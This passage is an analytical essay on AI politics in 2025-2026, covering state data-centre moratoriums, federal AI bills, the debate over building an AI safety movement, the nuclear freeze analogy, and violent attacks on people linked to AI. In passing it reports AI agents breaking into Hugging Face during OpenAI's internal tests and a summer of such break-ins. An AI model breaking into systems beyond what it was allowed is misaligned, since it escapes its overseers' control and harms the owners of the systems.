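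Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, changed his position more than most. In November 2025 he called Texas the epicentre of AI development. In June 2026 he asked the legislature to repeal tax breaks for data centres and require the centres to pay for their own power connections, according to FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. In August he ordered that no new data centre could connect to the state's power grid until regulators had audited it.

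Abbott most likely adopted the new policy because of voters. A University of Texas poll released in June found that 56% of Texas voters opposed data centres in their own community, and Abbott had only a slim lead over his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, according to Reason's *Greg Abbott Once Called Texas the 'Epicenter' of AI* (2026). He was also going against his party's leader, Trump, who called the policy a mistake, according to KERA News' *Gov. Greg Abbott touts tech company cooperation* (2026).

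The order's effect is less clear. KERA News' *Texas governor's data center moratorium prompts calls for special legislative session* (2026) reported that the state's regulators asked legislators for more authority, and that a former grid watchdog questioned whether anyone could enforce the order without new laws. Abbott refused to call a special session. According to CBS News' *Abbott says his data center pause in Texas is working*, he told reporters that no new data centres were coming on board, but also that fewer than 10% of the operators asked for information had replied. The grid operator had its own reason to be selective, because it had received requests for more than five times the state's record demand. It had approved a stricter screening process in June, so the magazine *Reason* called the order unnecessary.

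Hinojosa beat Abbott and has promised a moratorium of her own. The incoming governors of Georgia and Ohio have also pledged to pause large projects, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* reported that of the 34 winning candidates for governor tracked by the research project Data Center Watch, 32 favoured tighter rules and 12 favoured bans or moratoriums. One of them, David Crowley of Wisconsin, had opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him.

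Residents have stopped or slowed particular data centers, but developers have started others faster. Opposition delayed or blocked at least 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in Platformer. The National reports that the capacity under construction still grew by 48% between December and June.

The companies have changed their message and some of their spending. After Abbott's order, Meta announced a fund for water, energy, teachers and emergency workers, and OpenAI promised to pay for its own infrastructure in Texas. Hinojosa said that rules the companies cheered for must have been written for them. Two days after the midterms, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked policymakers for clear rules. These promises may bring residents lower bills and less noise, but none of them would slow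 the development of more powerful models.

### What Washington did

By the end of September, the federal government had required little of AI companies. In June, Trump ordered officials to develop a voluntary framework with the companies that build the most advanced models (Jones Walker, *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"*, 2026). On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was also voluntary, according to the Associated Press. Congress looked unlikely to pass more before the election than what News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called a "relatively toothless measure" on electricity costs.

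The election has led to action in Congress but no law on AI safety so far. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that includes measures to protect households from data centres' power costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

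The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, is the bill to watch. It would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A bipartisan House proposal that month would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). After the election, Lori Trahan, the Act's Democratic co-author, was reworking it to override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

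Democrats will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 that most bills need, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. It rates bipartisan measures, such as online safety for children and limits on chip exports, as the most likely to pass.

### What the public won and what insiders won

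Protesters seem to have had little to do with the June order. Drawing on press reports, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie, wrote in ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis* that banks alarmed by what Claude Mythos could do to computer systems contacted the Treasury, which brought in the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The administration had promised to leave AI alone, but it intervened because senior people were frightened. Public opinion may have made this easier, but nobody had to organise public support first.

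Public pressure had its clearest federal win in July 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht gives much of the credit to popular opposition, which reached senators through conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He thinks PauseAI's contribution was tiny by comparison.

The table gives a rough judgement of what drove each decision.

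| Decision | Binding? | What seems to have driven it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Yes | Public opposition, voiced by prominent conservatives |
| Order for a voluntary federal framework, June 2026 | No | Fear of cyberattacks among banks and senior officials |
| Texas pauses grid connections, August 2026 | Partly | Voters, with an election close, and an overloaded grid |
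| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Unclear |
| Towns ban or limit data centres, November 2026 | Yes | Voters, directly |
| New rule on Chinese firms' use of restricted chips abroad, November 2026 | Yes | Security concerns and a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia |

The accord is hard to classify because it followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents and came five weeks before an election, and either could have brought the executives to the White House. In the other decisions, the public had the most influence on questions about land and electricity, while insiders had the most on those about the models themselves.

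### The case against building a movement

Leicht published his essay in September 2025, when PauseAI was growing and Yudkowsky and Soares were about to release their book. He objects to deliberately building one broad movement for AI safety. He notes that arguments about losing control of AI have never drawn a large street protest, so a mass movement would have to draw on people who care about jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of technology companies. Its message would have to be simple enough for all of them.

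The right AI policy keeps changing, and a public movement may struggle to change with it. A movement formed a few years ago might have demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, or special rules for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Leicht thinks both demands would now be unworkable. Experts can switch to a new proposal in a week, but people who have marched for the old one may see the switch as a betrayal. He contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, while nobody can see whether the risk of extinction from AI has fallen.

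Leicht's other example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. It united very different people behind one demand but, he says, could not transfer them to another issue. That example is less convincing now, because Nigel Farage has gathered many of the same voters in a new party, Reform UK.

Da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement needs one clear demand, and that a pause is only a means, which they would drop if a better one appeared. Their control of the PauseAI name can keep local groups focused on the subject, but it can't stop the wider public from caring more about water. The demand has not yet changed, so whether their control would survive a change is untested.

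The events of 2026 mostly support Leicht's fear about drift. Public anger produced its strongest rules on data centre construction, and Leicht told ChinaTalk that moratoriums pause this construction without pausing AI development. Yglesias (2026) had argued in February that people who object to data centres worry about local effects, not AI. The term "existential risk" is also contested. It often refers to human extinction, but *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (Schneier, 2026) calls the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society.

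Residents who opposed data centres to keep their town quiet, however, never promised to prevent extinction, so their campaign has not drifted from its purpose. Some politicians have also connected this local anger to the most serious risks from AI. William Lawrence won a House seat in Michigan after building his campaign on opposition to local data centres, and he also wants a pause in AI development. In a comment on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reader points out that the Sanders bill to stop new data centres would also ban exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against existential risks.

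In Leicht's view, a vague movement also lets politicians respond to calls for AI regulation with rules that do nothing for safety. Suppose a government stopped companies from selling AI agents to employers but let them keep building better agents for their own use. Ruth, the invented bookkeeper from Ohio, would keep her job and might stop writing letters. The danger of losing control of AI would remain, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI's own tests and had never been released to customers. Abbott's order, which the companies quickly welcomed, suggests that politicians will look for easy answers. But Congress is at least considering a better one, since the FRONTIER Act covers models that a company uses only internally.

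Leicht also fears that organisers will make genuine concern look manufactured. If the administration can trace a wave of calls to one funder, it may dismiss every caller. Da Rui and Fournes answer that worry about AI is rising anyway, and that people will express it in more hostile ways if nobody organises them. So far, accusing data-centre campaigns of being manufactured has not worked well. Some people have blamed Chinese propaganda for the backlash, which ChinaTalk's host called embarrassing. *The year tech started losing* (Weigel, 2026) describes how politicians in both parties still turned against the industry. Officials can dismiss thousands of messages sent through the same website as a funder's work much more easily than they can dismiss a secret ballot.

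According to *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, Leicht expects a movement to make AI policy more chaotic and partisan, and thinks a pause appeals only to the radical wings of both parties. PauseAI tries to avoid partisanship by using language that mainstream voters of any party can accept, and its Brussels conference had speakers from four political families. Newsweek's scores put the parties in Congress far apart on data centres overall but close on AI safety. The parties can also agree on particular rules for data centres. In November, 73 senators voted to advance the bill on power costs, more than either party has. Leicht's objection could look much stronger after two years in which Democrats hold hearings and Trump vetoes bills.

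His last objection is that protesters will damage the experts who work quietly with officials. He accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only if people can tell them apart. He doubts officials would distinguish groups that share funders and a name for their cause. Da Rui and Fournes reply that protesters and policy experts do different jobs and need each other. They also stress that PauseAI and PauseAI US are separate organisations. A reader answered that the public will credit or blame both for whatever either does, however often they explain the difference.

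Officials gave no public sign in 2026 that they had stopped listening to experts, and the White House became more interested in AI's dangers while the protests were growing. This is only modestly reassuring, because an official who quietly declines a meeting leaves no record. Leicht would prefer narrow groups that speak for one constituency, such as Encode, which campaigns on behalf of young people. The bereaved parents who testified to the Senate show how much such a group can do. But somebody would still need to ask for rules on the most powerful models, and neither parents nor artists have a special reason to.

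### The nuclear freeze of the early 1980s

An earlier American movement, the nuclear freeze campaign, did have one simple demand about a danger to everyone. In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. People could support this "freeze" without understanding missile design.

The movement grew quickly. In June 1982 about a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament. That autumn, voters approved referendums on the freeze in nine of the ten states that held them. President Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, said in October that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the movement's honest supporters. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

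The resolution was not binding, and an amendment would have ended the freeze if weapons cuts did not follow. Later that month the House also voted to release money for a new nuclear missile, the MX. The Senate rejected the freeze, and the two countries never froze their arsenals. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

Historians disagree about whether the movement changed policy in other ways. Lawrence Wittner credits anti-nuclear protest with pushing Reagan towards disarmament, and the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf argues that the freeze campaign helped bring Reagan's government into talks on long-range missiles in 1982. Others credit Reagan's military build-up, his own dislike of nuclear weapons, or Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985. The 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of missiles came years after the movement peaked, so the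 protests can't be the only cause. They may still have made it politically easier for Reagan to negotiate.

The freeze suggests to AI campaigners that a clear demand may not be enough to change policy. Voting for the freeze did not stop many politicians from voting for the missile in the same month. The freeze also depended on Soviet cooperation, as a pause in AI development would depend on China's. Piqua's voters, by contrast, changed a charter that their own city had to follow.

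### Why 3.5% of the population is not a target

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it. The figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 with Maria Stephan. These campaigns tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupying power or win independence. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. In the United States that would be about 12 million people.

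A crowd of that size can bring down a regime because soldiers, police and civil servants start refusing orders, but an AI company can train a model without the marchers' cooperation. Such a large turnout may also be more a sign of success than a cause of it, since a campaign that attracts so many people has usually won over much of the country already. In 2020 Chenoweth described two campaigns, in Brunei and Bahrain, that had failed despite passing the threshold, and warned against treating it as a law. Most successful campaigns had won with fewer people.

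Ordinary reforms can need far fewer than 12 million active supporters. The 1982 nuclear freeze rally in New York drew about 0.4% of Americans, and the House passed the freeze resolution within a year. Monterey Park banned data centres after a campaign by local residents. A group that wants four more senators to vote for the FRONTIER Act would do better to count active supporters in those senators' states than to aim for 12 million nationwide.

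### Violence against people linked to AI

On 10 April 2026 a man threw a petrol bomb at the gate of the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Two days later two people shot at the house from a car. The same month, 13 gunshots woke a city councillor in Indianapolis, who found a note on his doorstep reading "No data centers". A few days earlier, he had spoken in favour of rezoning land for a data centre. Naughton (2026) described the attacks in *Tech bros, beware* as part of a move from theory to direct action.

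Research on other movements mostly suggests that violence costs a cause support. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests became somewhat more Democratic. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but should have little other effect on their votes. He concluded that the violence moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points. In a 2018 experiment by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, people who read about violence by anti-racist protesters thought the protesters less reasonable and identified with them less.

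There are exceptions. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands found that after the 1992 riot in Los Angeles, local voters became more willing to spend money on public schools. All of this research is about crowds or organised protesters, and the public may not blame a whole movement for one person who acts alone.

The April attacks did not visibly slow the backlash. Opposition to local data centres in Annenberg's panel still rose sharply by the summer, though it might have risen further without the attacks. A poll also can't measure how many councillors have since become afraid to hold a public meeting. Officials who feel threatened have good reason to stop meeting campaigners of any kind, which is the damage to quieter work that Leicht feared.

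Da Rui and Fournes consider an association with violence the hardest failure to repair unless a group acts fast. PauseAI has promised to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence and to refuse to work with them. But an attacker doesn't have to belong to any group, so PauseAI may have to answer for people it has never met.
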